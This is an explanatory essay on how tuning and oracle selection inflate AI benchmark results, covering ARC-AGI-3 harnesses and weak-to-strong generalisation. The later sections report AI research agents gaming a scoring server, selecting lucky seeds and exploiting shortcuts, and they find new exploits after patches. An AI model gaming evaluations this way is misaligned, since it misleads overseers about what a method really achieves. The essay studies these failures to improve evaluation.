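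Chollet took OpenAI's result calmly. The Decoder quotes him as saying that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", which he can accept if developers clearly report the settings and the cost. In September ARC Prize adopted roughly that position. It now reports results from two harnesses, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every model and carries forward only the notes the model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter also uses the memory features each developer built for its own model, such as retained reasoning and compaction.

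The next table gives scores on the semi-private games. The GPT-6 Astra scores come from the foundation's September post. For the later models, the Standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the adapter scores and dates come from ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* does not label the harness, but its scores for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 match the adapter scores in Faisal. Its score for Claude Fable 5.2 is presumably an adapter score too, because it is far above the model's Standard score.

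| Model | Date listed | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness changes which model leads. Claude Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the Standard harness and slightly behind it with the adapter, although both adapter scores are so near the maximum that they are weak evidence of which model is better. The harness also affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning the foundation allowed did. Across six levels of reasoning effort, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

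Readers who see only one of the two numbers can easily be misled. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including the site's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the improvement is still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

### When a low score is the dangerous mistake

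Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model can break into a company's computer network, and will release it if it can't. Then a score that is too low does more harm than one that is too high. People who want to misuse the model after its release will try different prompts, give it tools and keep whatever works, so testers who do none of this will underestimate the danger.

The TR87 result shows how large the mistake can be. A tester who stopped at 0.0% would have reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could not play the game, even though it could score 97.1% with better software around it. For this purpose it doesn't matter much that someone tuned the harness on the test task itself, because one success is enough to show that the model can do the task in some reasonable set-up.

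However, the harness must not contain the answer. The foundation's replay program would score 100% on the public games with any model or none. Failure is also harder to interpret than success. Two scores of 0.0% on BP35 show only that one harness didn't help, and a different one might have.

None of this justifies tuning when the claim is that a model behaves safely. Scaffolds can change measured safety as well as measured ability. A developer who adjusts prompts and tools until a dangerous ability appears is working against their own interest in releasing the model, which makes their claim more cautious. If they adjust the prompts and tools until bad behaviour disappears, and then report how rarely it occurs, the tuning favours the result they want.

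### Do general harnesses transfer?

Many builders of ARC-AGI-3 harnesses describe their designs as general. Most of the evidence for this comes from the 25 public games, which the builders could study as much as they liked.

The best-known example is Schema, a harness in which the model writes the rules of a game as a computer program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (July 2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported 99% using two Claude models and 95% using GPT-5.6 Sol. Planning matters a great deal because wasted moves lower the score. In a follow-up paper, *Schema: Discovering Unknown Environments via Agentic Program Induction* (2026), an agent with a correct program for a level but no planner took 233 actions, while the full system took 65. If the human baseline had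 been 65 actions, the slower run would have scored less than 8%.

Zeng and colleagues used the scores to help reach 99%. They played every game once, used a stronger model to replay those that scored below 80, and kept the higher result for each game. They disclosed this rule and applied it unchanged to all games. But a player facing a new game would not know its score, because the score depends on a human baseline that the player can't see.

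*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) is more open about the problem than most. Its agent contains no game-specific instructions, but its developers did most of their work on the game ls20, and they say that only the private games can directly test whether the approach generalises. A team can also benefit from tuning on the public games without doing any itself, by borrowing from another project. NVIDIA presents its agent AVO as general-purpose and chose not to give it a component for modelling ARC-AGI-3 games, but several parts of its task interface drew on *VISTA* (2026), a harness whose developers evaluated it on the 25 public games.

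Karten took a more convincing approach with *Continual Harness*, which lets a model store memories, write reusable skills and revise its own prompt. Karten first evaluated it on two Pokémon games, where it started without any hand-made tools, and only then moved to ARC-AGI-3. Karten didn't learn the rules of ARC-AGI-3 from Pokémon, so success on the new games is better evidence than the same success from a harness built for them. However, the ARC-AGI-3 games were again the public ones.

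The prize competition is a stricter test because the foundation ranks entries on games the contestants have never seen. Contestants know what kind of game to expect and build for it, so all of their work is domain-specific by the foundation's definition. That work still carries over to new games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56% in the results of 4 December 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another purpose-built system, which scored 75.56% on the leaderboard visible to contestants during the contest. Its agents record confirmed and rejected rules in files as they play, and Frieder did not train it on the test games.

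In *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*, ARC Prize gave first place among the open-source entries up to 30 June to an earlier entry from Tufa Labs, a small model that plays by writing and running Python code. ARC Prize called it similar to the Duke harness. This bears directly on the foundation's harness experiment, because the general approach that scored 0.0% on BP35 led on unseen games three months later. The idea of treating a game as a programming problem transferred, but that may be weak evidence about the details of the original harness.

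Comparing public and private scores also requires knowing which games are harder, and the foundation has given conflicting answers. Its launch paper calls the public set "materially easier". ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, which is undated but describes the newer pair of harnesses, says the public games are harder and scores should be higher on the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in July 2026, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the launch paper. If the policy is right, a harness could be overfitted to the public games and still score no lower on the semi-private ones.

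### Who could have chosen the setting?

OpenAI's two settings seem different in kind from a program that replays winning moves. One way to distinguish them is to ask who could have chosen a setting without seeing the games.

| Choice | Could someone have made it without seeing the games? |
|---|---|
| Keep the model's reasoning and summarise long histories | Yes. OpenAI's own products already did this. |
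| Let the agent run code and search its own files | Yes. Ordinary coding agents have these tools. |
| Make the agent write the rules as a program and check it against past moves | Only someone who expected games with fixed rules. |
| Replay games that scored below 80 and keep the better result | They could write the rule, but they need the scores to apply it. |
| Replay human players' moves | No. |

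The third row is the hard case. Plenty of tasks outside ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules, so a harness that looks for them is useful elsewhere, but it would work poorly in a negotiation. The foundation notes that its games are deterministic and have definite goals, unlike much of the real world. A designer who relies on these properties has built some knowledge of the benchmark into the system, even without having seen any of the games.

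Another test is whether human testers had the same aids as the model. A human tester remembers their own thoughts from one move to the next, which is a good reason to let the model do so. But the testers had no scratch pad and could not run code, whereas the harness in *PRO-LONG* (2026) lets a model search its complete history with code. The foundation therefore treats GPT-6 Astra's results in that harness as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Code execution passes the first test but fails this one. Which test matters depends on whether the reader wants to compare the model with a person or find out what it could do at work.

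A bigger weakness is that the question is about who *could* have chosen a setting, while hidden tuning depends on how someone actually chose it. OpenAI could have turned on retained reasoning and compaction without seeing a game, but it did so after a bad score and a close look at the model's failures. Developers have much more reason to investigate a bad score than a good one, so such corrections will tend to push scores up even when each is justified. A developer could also try ten general settings on the public games and report the best, which would be ordinary tuning on the test.

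The settings therefore needed a trial on other games, and the foundation's September run came close to providing one. The foundation applied the same two features to games that OpenAI could not study, and GPT-6 Astra's best score rose by 37 points. The same model did much worse when the harness discarded its reasoning, which training alone would not explain, even if OpenAI had trained this newer model on similar games in the meantime. This is good evidence that the July gain was more than a fit to 25 public games. It supports using these features with OpenAI's models on long tasks where memory matters, but it gives no reason to expect the same gain from a model trained to work without them.

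## Whether selection used information the method should not have

OpenAI found its two ARC-AGI-3 settings by studying bad scores, but its customers can use the same settings without seeing a game. Many methods must meet a harder standard because researchers promote them as working without something, such as labels, trial runs, or data from the place where people will use them. If researchers choose the settings using something that users will lack, the published score applies to a situation that no user will be in. Researchers call this oracle selection.

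A reviewer can check for such information by listing everything the user will have in practice, then asking whether the researchers could have made each of their choices from that list alone. For example, a developer trains an X-ray-reading program on data from five hospitals and sells it to a sixth, claiming it works anywhere. Choosing the learning rate on labelled X-rays from the first five hospitals passes the check, but choosing it on labelled X-rays from the sixth fails, because future buyers won't have labelled theirs.

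Even with a clean test set, selection can use information the method should not have. The developer could tune on half of the buyer's labelled X-rays and test once on the other half. The score would be accurate for a hospital that has its own labelled X-rays for tuning, but the developer is selling the program to hospitals that have none.

### Images from an unseen domain

The X-ray program is an example of domain generalisation, in which a model learns from several sources of data, called domains, and then has to work on a source it has never seen. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) noticed that some researchers never explained how they chose their hyperparameters, and so might have used the test domain to choose them. Like Jordan and colleagues, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard a method as incomplete if it has no rule for choosing its hyperparameters.

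They compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets. For each algorithm and test domain, they drew 20 random settings and chose among them by three different rules. They ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average accuracy for plain training, which minimises the error on all training images together, and for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that support the same classifier in every training domain.

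| How they chose the setting | Plain training, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Plain training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back images from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leaving out each training domain in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test domain (oracle) | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

With the oracle, IRM goes from a point behind plain training to slightly ahead. The reversal comes entirely from Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label changes from domain to domain. On the other six datasets, plain training leads IRM by about one point without the oracle and nearly two with it. On Colored MNIST, a network that relies on colour can do well on images from the training domains, and only images from the test domain show that colour has become misleading.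 Tuning IRM on the test domain and plain training on the training domains would give IRM an 18-point lead on this dataset. When both are tuned the same way, IRM leads by 12 points with the oracle and has no lead with held-back training images.

No algorithm beat plain training by more than one point on average, whichever selection rule Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used. Their plain training also beat the best published results on four standard datasets, by 0.8 to 2 points. These results don't prove that the earlier papers tuned on test domains, or that the specialised methods are useless. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network and varied the training images more, which might have helped the other methods too.

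*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) asked researchers to limit access to the test domain and to label results from oracle selection, which uses test-domain data to choose a model. In its own study, each algorithm could be evaluated on the test domain 20 times, and those evaluations could not be used to decide when to stop training. An example of such labeling is *SAND-mask* (2021), which reports results from training-domain and oracle selection in separate tables.

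### Prompts that needed a large validation set

In few-shot prompting, a user gives a language model a few solved examples followed by a new problem. The method is attractive because the user needs only those examples. But accuracy depends heavily on the wording around them, which someone has to choose.

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out that researchers had often chosen prompts and settings using large validation sets. They tested what happens when only the few examples are available. They had nine models, the largest being GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, complete facts such as a person's birthplace. Each of the 41 kinds of fact had five examples and about 12 candidate prompts. One way they chose a prompt was cross-validation, which hides one example at a time and measures how well the model predicts it from the other four.

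Prompts chosen from the examples alone were better than a random choice but scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt, closing only 20 to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. For the largest model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. Perez and colleagues also tried using up to 40 examples instead of five with smaller models, but this did not clearly help. They appear to have picked the best prompt on the same 120 or so test examples that produced its score, so some of its lead over the other prompts may be luck.

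Perez and colleagues also retested ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on a standard set of eight language tasks. It averaged 77.2 when its settings were chosen on validation data, but 73.0 when they were chosen by cross-validation on its 32 training examples, slightly less than the 73.9 from choosing them at random. The lower score put ADAPET behind two earlier methods, which had published scores of 76.8 and 74.1. But Perez and colleagues suspected that the designers of some earlier methods had used validation examples too, in which case those methods' scores would also drop if their settings were chosen without them.

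The most extreme case Perez and colleagues mention is CLIP, a model that matches images with text and became known for classifying ImageNet photographs "zero-shot", or without any labelled examples. The published code showed that CLIP's developers had tuned the prompts and label names on ImageNet's training set of 1.28 million labelled images. The developers reported a 5% gain from the prompts alone. Perez and colleagues proposed counting every example used to decide anything about a few-shot method, including its prompt and design, which would put CLIP's ImageNet result at over a million examples.

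### Group labels that come back during tuning

A model can be accurate on average and still fail badly on a small group. In Waterbirds, a standard test of this problem, most waterbirds appear in front of water, so a model that relies on the background misclassifies waterbirds on land. Labelling the background of every training image is expensive, so researchers have looked for methods that don't need group labels.

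Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a simple method, JTT. It trains a model briefly, then trains a second model with extra copies of the training images that the first got wrong. Training requires no group labels, but Liu and colleagues state that they tuned the method on a small validation set that had them. They also measured how JTT and two similar methods performed when tuned without group labels. The scores below are accuracies on the worst-off group. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs in which the model has to recognise blond hair and tends to fail on blond men.

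| Method | Waterbirds, tuned without group labels | Waterbirds, tuned with them | CelebA, tuned without group labels | CelebA, tuned with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Plain training tuned with group labels scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA, higher than JTT tuned without them. Tuning JTT with group labels raised its score by 24 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA. These gains were larger than the 14 and 34 points gained by switching from plain training to JTT when both were tuned with group labels.

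JTT can still be a good choice, because it needs very few group labels. On Waterbirds, a validation set of 119 images worked as well as the full one. A user who already knows which groups to worry about and can label 119 images by group has all the information the method needs. The stronger claim, that JTT works without any group labels, does not hold.

Later work has tried to remove group labels from tuning as well. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) clusters the validation images and chooses settings by performance on the worst cluster. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) also uses inferred groups. It reports gaps in worst-group accuracy of about 10, 16 and 25 points between the best and worst settings on three datasets, so the choice of settings still matters a lot. When the groups are unknown, the benchmark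 in *Change is Hard* (2023) instead uses accuracy on the worst class, which can be measured on any dataset with class labels.

Choosing settings by worst-group performance remains common where group labels exist. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) sets its main parameter that way. One variant in the same experiments reached 89.9% average accuracy but only 18.5% on the worst group even when tuned this way, so selection can't help a method that has no good setting. Tuning on the worst group can also mislead when there are few group labels. In experiments for *ShakyPrepend* (2026), it helped the worst group in runs with 26,000 training points. With 260 points, it sometimes produced worse results for that group than tuning on total error did, because an error rate measured on a handful of examples is mostly noise.

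### Learning from a log, tuning by trial

Offline reinforcement learning is for situations where trial and error is dangerous or expensive, such as health care or driving. The agent learns from a log of past actions and their results, and doesn't act until training is over. Yet researchers usually chose hyperparameters by running every trained agent in the environment and keeping the best. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this relies on the trial and error that offline learning is meant to avoid.

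How much this selection matters depends on how many trials a user can run. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2021) reanalysed published results for a simulated hopping robot. It compared CQL, a leading offline algorithm, with behavioural cloning, which imitates the actions in the log. If the user can try only one randomly chosen agent, behavioural cloning scores 1,794 on average and CQL 1,773. With three trials, the scores are 2,179 and 2,072. Behavioural cloning had only three settings to try, so its score stops there, while CQL overtakes it somewhere between four and eight trials and reaches 2,832 after 30. A typical paper would report 2,832 against 2,179, which is accurate if the user can test 30 agents but misleading if the user can test only two.

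Paine and colleagues tested whether logged data alone is enough to choose a good agent. They trained 256 agents per task with different settings and algorithms, ranked them using only the log, and then ran each one for 100 episodes to check the rankings. The agents' own estimates of their future reward were a poor guide. On some tasks with a simulated humanoid, the algorithm that looked best by these estimates was the worst. Making a new estimate of each agent's reward from the log after training worked much better, and under the right conditions it led to agents close to the best available.

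This is encouraging, but Paine and colleagues used the real episodes to find out which ranking method worked. A user with only a log would have to trust that the same method works on a new task. For one rival method, they tried several thresholds and kept the best. The rival still performed worse, which strengthens their conclusion. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call the general problem "a chicken-and-egg situation", because methods for choosing hyperparameters offline often have hyperparameters of their own. They designed selection methods without hyperparameters and showed that these worked on benchmarks that included Atari games.

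*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) reports that undocumented trial runs were still common five years later. It defines a method as an algorithm plus a fixed range for each hyperparameter, so that researchers can't quietly use a different range for each task. Its evaluation reports the score for every number of trial episodes, and each trial gives only one noisy result, as it would in reality. On one task, a few more trials led to a worse choice of agent for a while, because some mediocre agents occasionally had excellent episodes.

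None of the ten algorithms that Jackson and colleagues tested did well on all nine datasets. On tasks other than robot locomotion, the algorithms that learn a simulator from the log never ranked above sixth and never beat imitation. Their inventors had tested them only on locomotion. The code for these algorithms also contained the real environment's rule for when an episode ends. The algorithms should not have had this information, and a check of the tuning alone would have missed it. Jackson and colleagues kept the rule so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones, but urged others to drop it.

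### A weak model teaching a strong one

In AI safety, oracle selection matters most for methods meant to work where nobody knows the right answers. People now train AI systems partly by judging their outputs. If a future system writes a million lines of code that no human can follow, human judgements of that code will often be wrong, and developers will have no better judgements to tune on.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a stand-in for this problem at OpenAI, with a small model in the place of the human supervisor. It works in three steps:

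1. Train a small, weak model on true labels, then have it label new examples. Some of these labels will be wrong.
2. Train a larger, stronger model on the weak model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on true labels, to see how well it could have done.

If the strong student merely copies its teacher, it will repeat the teacher's mistakes. The hope is that it already knows how to do the task from its earlier training, and that the flawed labels are enough to bring this out. Burns and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

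PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on true labels − weak teacher)

In one experiment, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, taught a much stronger vision model. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate. The stronger model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was therefore (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or 41.5%. Each one-point gain in the student's accuracy raises the PGR by 5.5 points here, and by more when teacher and student are closer in ability, so a small advantage in tuning can raise the PGR substantially.

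The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and reward modelling (predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer). When the smallest teacher supervised the largest student on language tasks, the median PGR was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% with a confidence loss, an extra training term that rewards the student for confident answers even when they differ from the teacher's. On reward modelling, ordinary training gave a PGR of only about 10%.

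True labels could have influenced these results in several places:

| Choice | How Burns and colleagues made it | Possible without true labels? |
|---|---|---|
| When to stop training on language tasks | Agreement with the weak labels on held-back data | Yes |
| When to stop training on chess and reward modelling | A fixed number of passes through the data | Yes, once someone has picked the number |
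| The settings of each method | Tuning on smaller models and 8 of the 22 language datasets, apparently with true labels | No, but a user could copy the values |
| Which method to recommend for each kind of task | Comparing scores on true labels | No |
| The best possible stopping point, in a separate analysis | Scores on true labels during training | No |

Stopping time matters because the student often improves at first and then gets worse as it learns its teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, also warns against training the strong model for too long, but researchers still have to choose when to stop. When Burns and colleagues used true labels to find the best stopping point, PGR rose by about 5 points on reward modelling. On language tasks, it was 15 points higher than at the end of training and 10 points higher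 than when they used the weak labels to decide when to stop.

OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper calls early stopping based on true labels "cheating" and says that it isn't a valid method. The headline figure of nearly 80% doesn't depend on it, because those runs used weak labels to decide when to stop. OpenAI's public announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), lists "optimal early stopping" among approaches that show "signs of life", but doesn't mention that finding the optimum took true labels.

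The rest of the development process is harder to judge. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their methods against true labels many times, but they held back GPT-4 itself and about half of the language tasks until the end. Holding back GPT-4 helps protect the 80% figure, because GPT-4 is the student in that result. The confidence loss also assumes that half of the answers in each batch should be "yes". This was true of their data because they had balanced the datasets using the true labels. They say that a user with unbalanced data should estimate the proportion from the weak labels, and that the assumption usually made little difference.

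The choice between methods seems a bigger problem than the stopping time. The confidence loss worked best on language tasks, training through a chain of intermediate-sized models worked best on chess, and extra training on unlabelled conversations worked best on reward modelling. The chain gave only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling. Someone supervising a system on a new kind of task without true labels would not know which of the three to use. Burns and colleagues say that none of their methods works in every setting, and describe them as proofs of concept.

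EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the language experiments, using labels from a teacher model with 0.5 billion parameters to train a student with 8 billion. It used only these weak labels to decide when to stop training, and used true labels for the final test. On four of the 25 datasets, every model was almost perfect, so there was no gap to recover. The student outperformed its teacher on each of the other 21. The basic effect therefore doesn't depend on using true labels to decide when to stop, or on OpenAI's models.

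The replication gives much weaker support for the confidence loss, which beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets but not by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.135). EleutherAI notes that the original results implied little effect at this size, so this was not a strong test of the 80% figure. None of its other changes to the training helped consistently. EleutherAI concludes that people supervising a more capable system would still need a source of truth better than ordinary human judgement to check that the system had generalised as they hoped. This need would be greater if AI systems searched for weak-to-strong methods automatically, because they could compare far more variants than a human team.

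### When an oracle result is fair

Oracle selection can reasonably be defended because it estimates how well a method could do if someone solved the problem of choosing its settings, which helps researchers decide what to work on. In the study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, the oracle raised plain training by only two points, so a better selection rule might not help much there. In weak-to-strong training, the large gain from ideal stopping suggested that it was worth finding ways to stop the student from learning its teacher's errors, and the confidence loss turned out to be one such way. When the gap between teacher and student was large, ideal stopping beat stopping on weak labels by 15 points under ordinary training but by only about 5 with the confidence loss.

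Researchers often call such a result an upper bound, but it is only a rough one. It can be too low because the search may have missed better settings, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say of their limit of 20 settings. It can also be too high because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck, as Burns and colleagues warn about their own best stopping points.

Reporting an oracle result is fair when the researchers label it as one and show alongside it a result obtained without the oracle. Liu and colleagues did this when they published JTT's 62.5% alongside its 86.7%, and Burns and colleagues did it for early stopping. Comparing one method's oracle score with another method's ordinary score is unfair, even if a footnote explains the difference.

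Whether an oracle result is enough also depends on the claim. As with a tuned harness, it may be enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability. But a paper claiming that a safety method will work where nobody has true labels needs to report the result without the oracle, because people relying on the method will have to choose its settings without those labels.

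## Whether a tuned result holds in a new environment

A researcher can choose every setting from permitted information and still end up with a method that works only in the environment where they developed it. A transfer test checks for this by running the finished method, unchanged, in an environment that played no part in its development. How much a good result shows depends on how different that environment is from the original. It might contain fresh questions from the same source, another dataset for the same task, a different task or a larger model. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another.

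Two studies that Anthropic published in 2026 are useful evidence because AI agents did the tuning and tried far more methods than a human team could have in the same time. This gave the agents many chances to fit their methods to the environment used to score them.

### Nine agents and one score

In the April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the weak-to-strong problem that Burns and colleagues had studied. The task was to pick which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap (a PGR of 0.23). The Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work at a cost of about $18,000.

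Each agent worked in its own sandbox and started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. The agents shared findings on a forum and could copy each other's code. They had no true labels, so to score a method, an agent sent its predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR.

The agents could do this as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, "our test set is a validation set with an OOD split". Out-of-distribution (OOD) data comes from a different source than the training data, and here part of the test came from two other collections of chatbot replies. The 0.97 is therefore a score on data that guided the search, and after so many queries the worst-case theory of adaptive testing guarantees very little about it. Limiting the number of submissions didn't help much, because under any practical cap the agents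 just used them more carefully. Only a cap of about ten submissions over hundreds of hours stopped them from gaming the score.

### One of the methods, step by step

The agents called one of their methods EM Posterior. It reached a PGR of 0.78, and it tries to work out which of the teacher's labels are wrong:

1. Ask the untrained student which of two replies is better, using several wordings and both orders, and record how strongly it leans each way.
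2. Estimate how reliable the teacher is on each pair. The estimate uses the teacher's confidence, the student's average lean, how much that lean varies with the wording, and whether the two models agree.
3. Combine the teacher's label with the student's lean to get a probability that each reply is the better one.
4. Train the student on these probabilities, then repeat the estimates twice, using the trained student's opinions in place of the untrained one's.

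Suppose the student gives reply A a 70% probability and the teacher picks B. If the teacher seems to be right 60% of the time on pairs like this, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or 61%, and the method overrules the teacher. If the teacher seems to be right 90% of the time, A gets only 21% and the method keeps the teacher's label.

The method needs a student whose own predictions are already useful. If the student assigns 50% to each option, the first calculation gives A a probability of 40%, and the method just repeats the teacher's choice with less confidence.

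### From chat to mathematics, code and Claude

Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had found on the chat data and tried them on two new tasks, judging whether maths solutions and code were correct. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. Its code score was about twice that of the best human-tuned method. The second method had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's judgements before training, which were much less accurate on code than on maths.

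These results are good evidence that the best method did more than fit one chat dataset, since a quirk in how people rate chatbot replies would hardly help with maths. But the researchers retuned the hyperparameters for each new task, which a user without true labels could not reliably do. They therefore tested whether the ideas carried over, but didn't test the methods with hyperparameters already fixed.

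Wen and colleagues also tried a method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system and data about which replies people find helpful. The method gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary says this was the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as EM Posterior, which had scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tried at this scale.

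The trial failed for much the same reason as the second method did on code. Sonnet 4's preferences between pairs of replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those preferences too crudely, because they made the model answer with a single letter without reasoning first. They may be right, and one failed trial of one method is weak evidence that the approach can't work on large models. But the trial does show that a high PGR on the small models did not guarantee a benefit when the method was used elsewhere.

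### Lucky seeds and shared shortcuts

Some of the agents' high scores came from luck that they had deliberately selected for. In an extreme case, an agent trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the model that scored best on the test, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Repeated selection can add more luck than picking the best seed once, because each generation learns from a model that the agent chose partly for its lucky answers on the test items. Testing on new questions from the same source would reveal this.

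Testing on new questions doesn't expose a shortcut that also works on those questions. On the maths task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher and label solutions by counting answers. On the code task, Wen and colleagues had collected solutions from many different language models so that no single model's style would reveal which solutions were correct. The agents learned to group solutions by the model that had probably written them, and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. They also gamed the tasks in other ways, none of which the researchers had predicted. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new ways to game it. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified such entries.

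Both tasks had out-of-distribution tests. The maths test used problems from AIME, a demanding American school competition, instead of the larger collection used for training, and the code test used harder problems than the training set. Methods that exploited the shortcuts passed these tests, probably because the researchers changed the problems but not how they generated the candidate solutions, so the most common answer was still usually right and each model's code still had distinctive features.

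An out-of-distribution test can only detect reliance on something that differs between the old data and the new. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, show how well such a test works when its designers know what to change. They gave seven AI agents three artificial prediction tasks, each with a planted shortcut. In one task, every record belonged to a source, such as a particular user or device, and the number to predict was the sum of three parts:

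target = part predictable from the features + fixed offset for that source + noise

The public test contained the same sources as the training data, so an agent could recover a source's offset by looking up its past values, without learning anything that would help on the hidden test, which contained only new sources.

Prasad and colleagues used two AI judges to decide which runs had exploited a shortcut. On average, the judges flagged 57% of runs. On the two tasks that involved predicting a number, the typical error in the flagged runs was 1.005 higher on the hidden test than on the public one, compared with a difference of 0.012 in the other runs. The judges saw the hidden scores before deciding, so this contrast partly reflects how they sorted the runs, but every run they flagged on these tasks did worse on the hidden data.

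The hidden test worked because Prasad and colleagues had planted the shortcut themselves and knew to leave it out. Wen and colleagues couldn't do this for shortcuts they hadn't thought of, and they recommend letting agents develop methods on several datasets and then testing the methods on entirely new ones. This is better than altering one feature of an old dataset, because a dataset that other people built in a different way is less likely to share an unknown flaw.

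It would take less work to look for signs of overfitting in the method itself, such as a long list of special tricks. To check for this, Wen and colleagues tracked the complexity of the agents' methods and found that it rose early in the search, then levelled off while PGR kept rising. This is mildly reassuring about methods that stack up tricks, but a complexity check would miss a method as simple as choosing the most common answer.

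### Ten failures, several benchmarks each

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used a different problem and a more careful test. Agents were asked to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each behaviour, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, and a separate AI monitor checked the code for rule-breaking. The method was then used to retrain the model, with a limit of about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

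The agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks at once. As with PGR, Chen and colleagues measured the share of a gap that a method closed on each benchmark, but here the gap ran from the untrained model's score to a perfect score.

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%. If it closes none of the gap on even one benchmark, its total is zero. An agent therefore can't do well by exploiting the easiest benchmark and neglecting the others.

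Two further tests did not count towards the agents' score. One was a benchmark for each behaviour, hidden from the agents. Chen and colleagues used it to select the best of the leading methods for that behaviour, so it served as validation data. The final test was Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model under examination, trying to bring out the bad behaviour. A judge model then rates the worst thing the examined model did on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers did not use these audits to select anything.

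The results for each behaviour come from the first version of Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The middle column shows the best score on the benchmarks the agents were optimising for.

| Behaviour | Share of the gap closed | What was new in the hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text-adventure games |
| Deception | 82% | Different incentives to deceive |
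| Prompt injection | 79% | A model using tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | Another family of attacks and another grader |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, in new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A different law, from a benchmark already in use |
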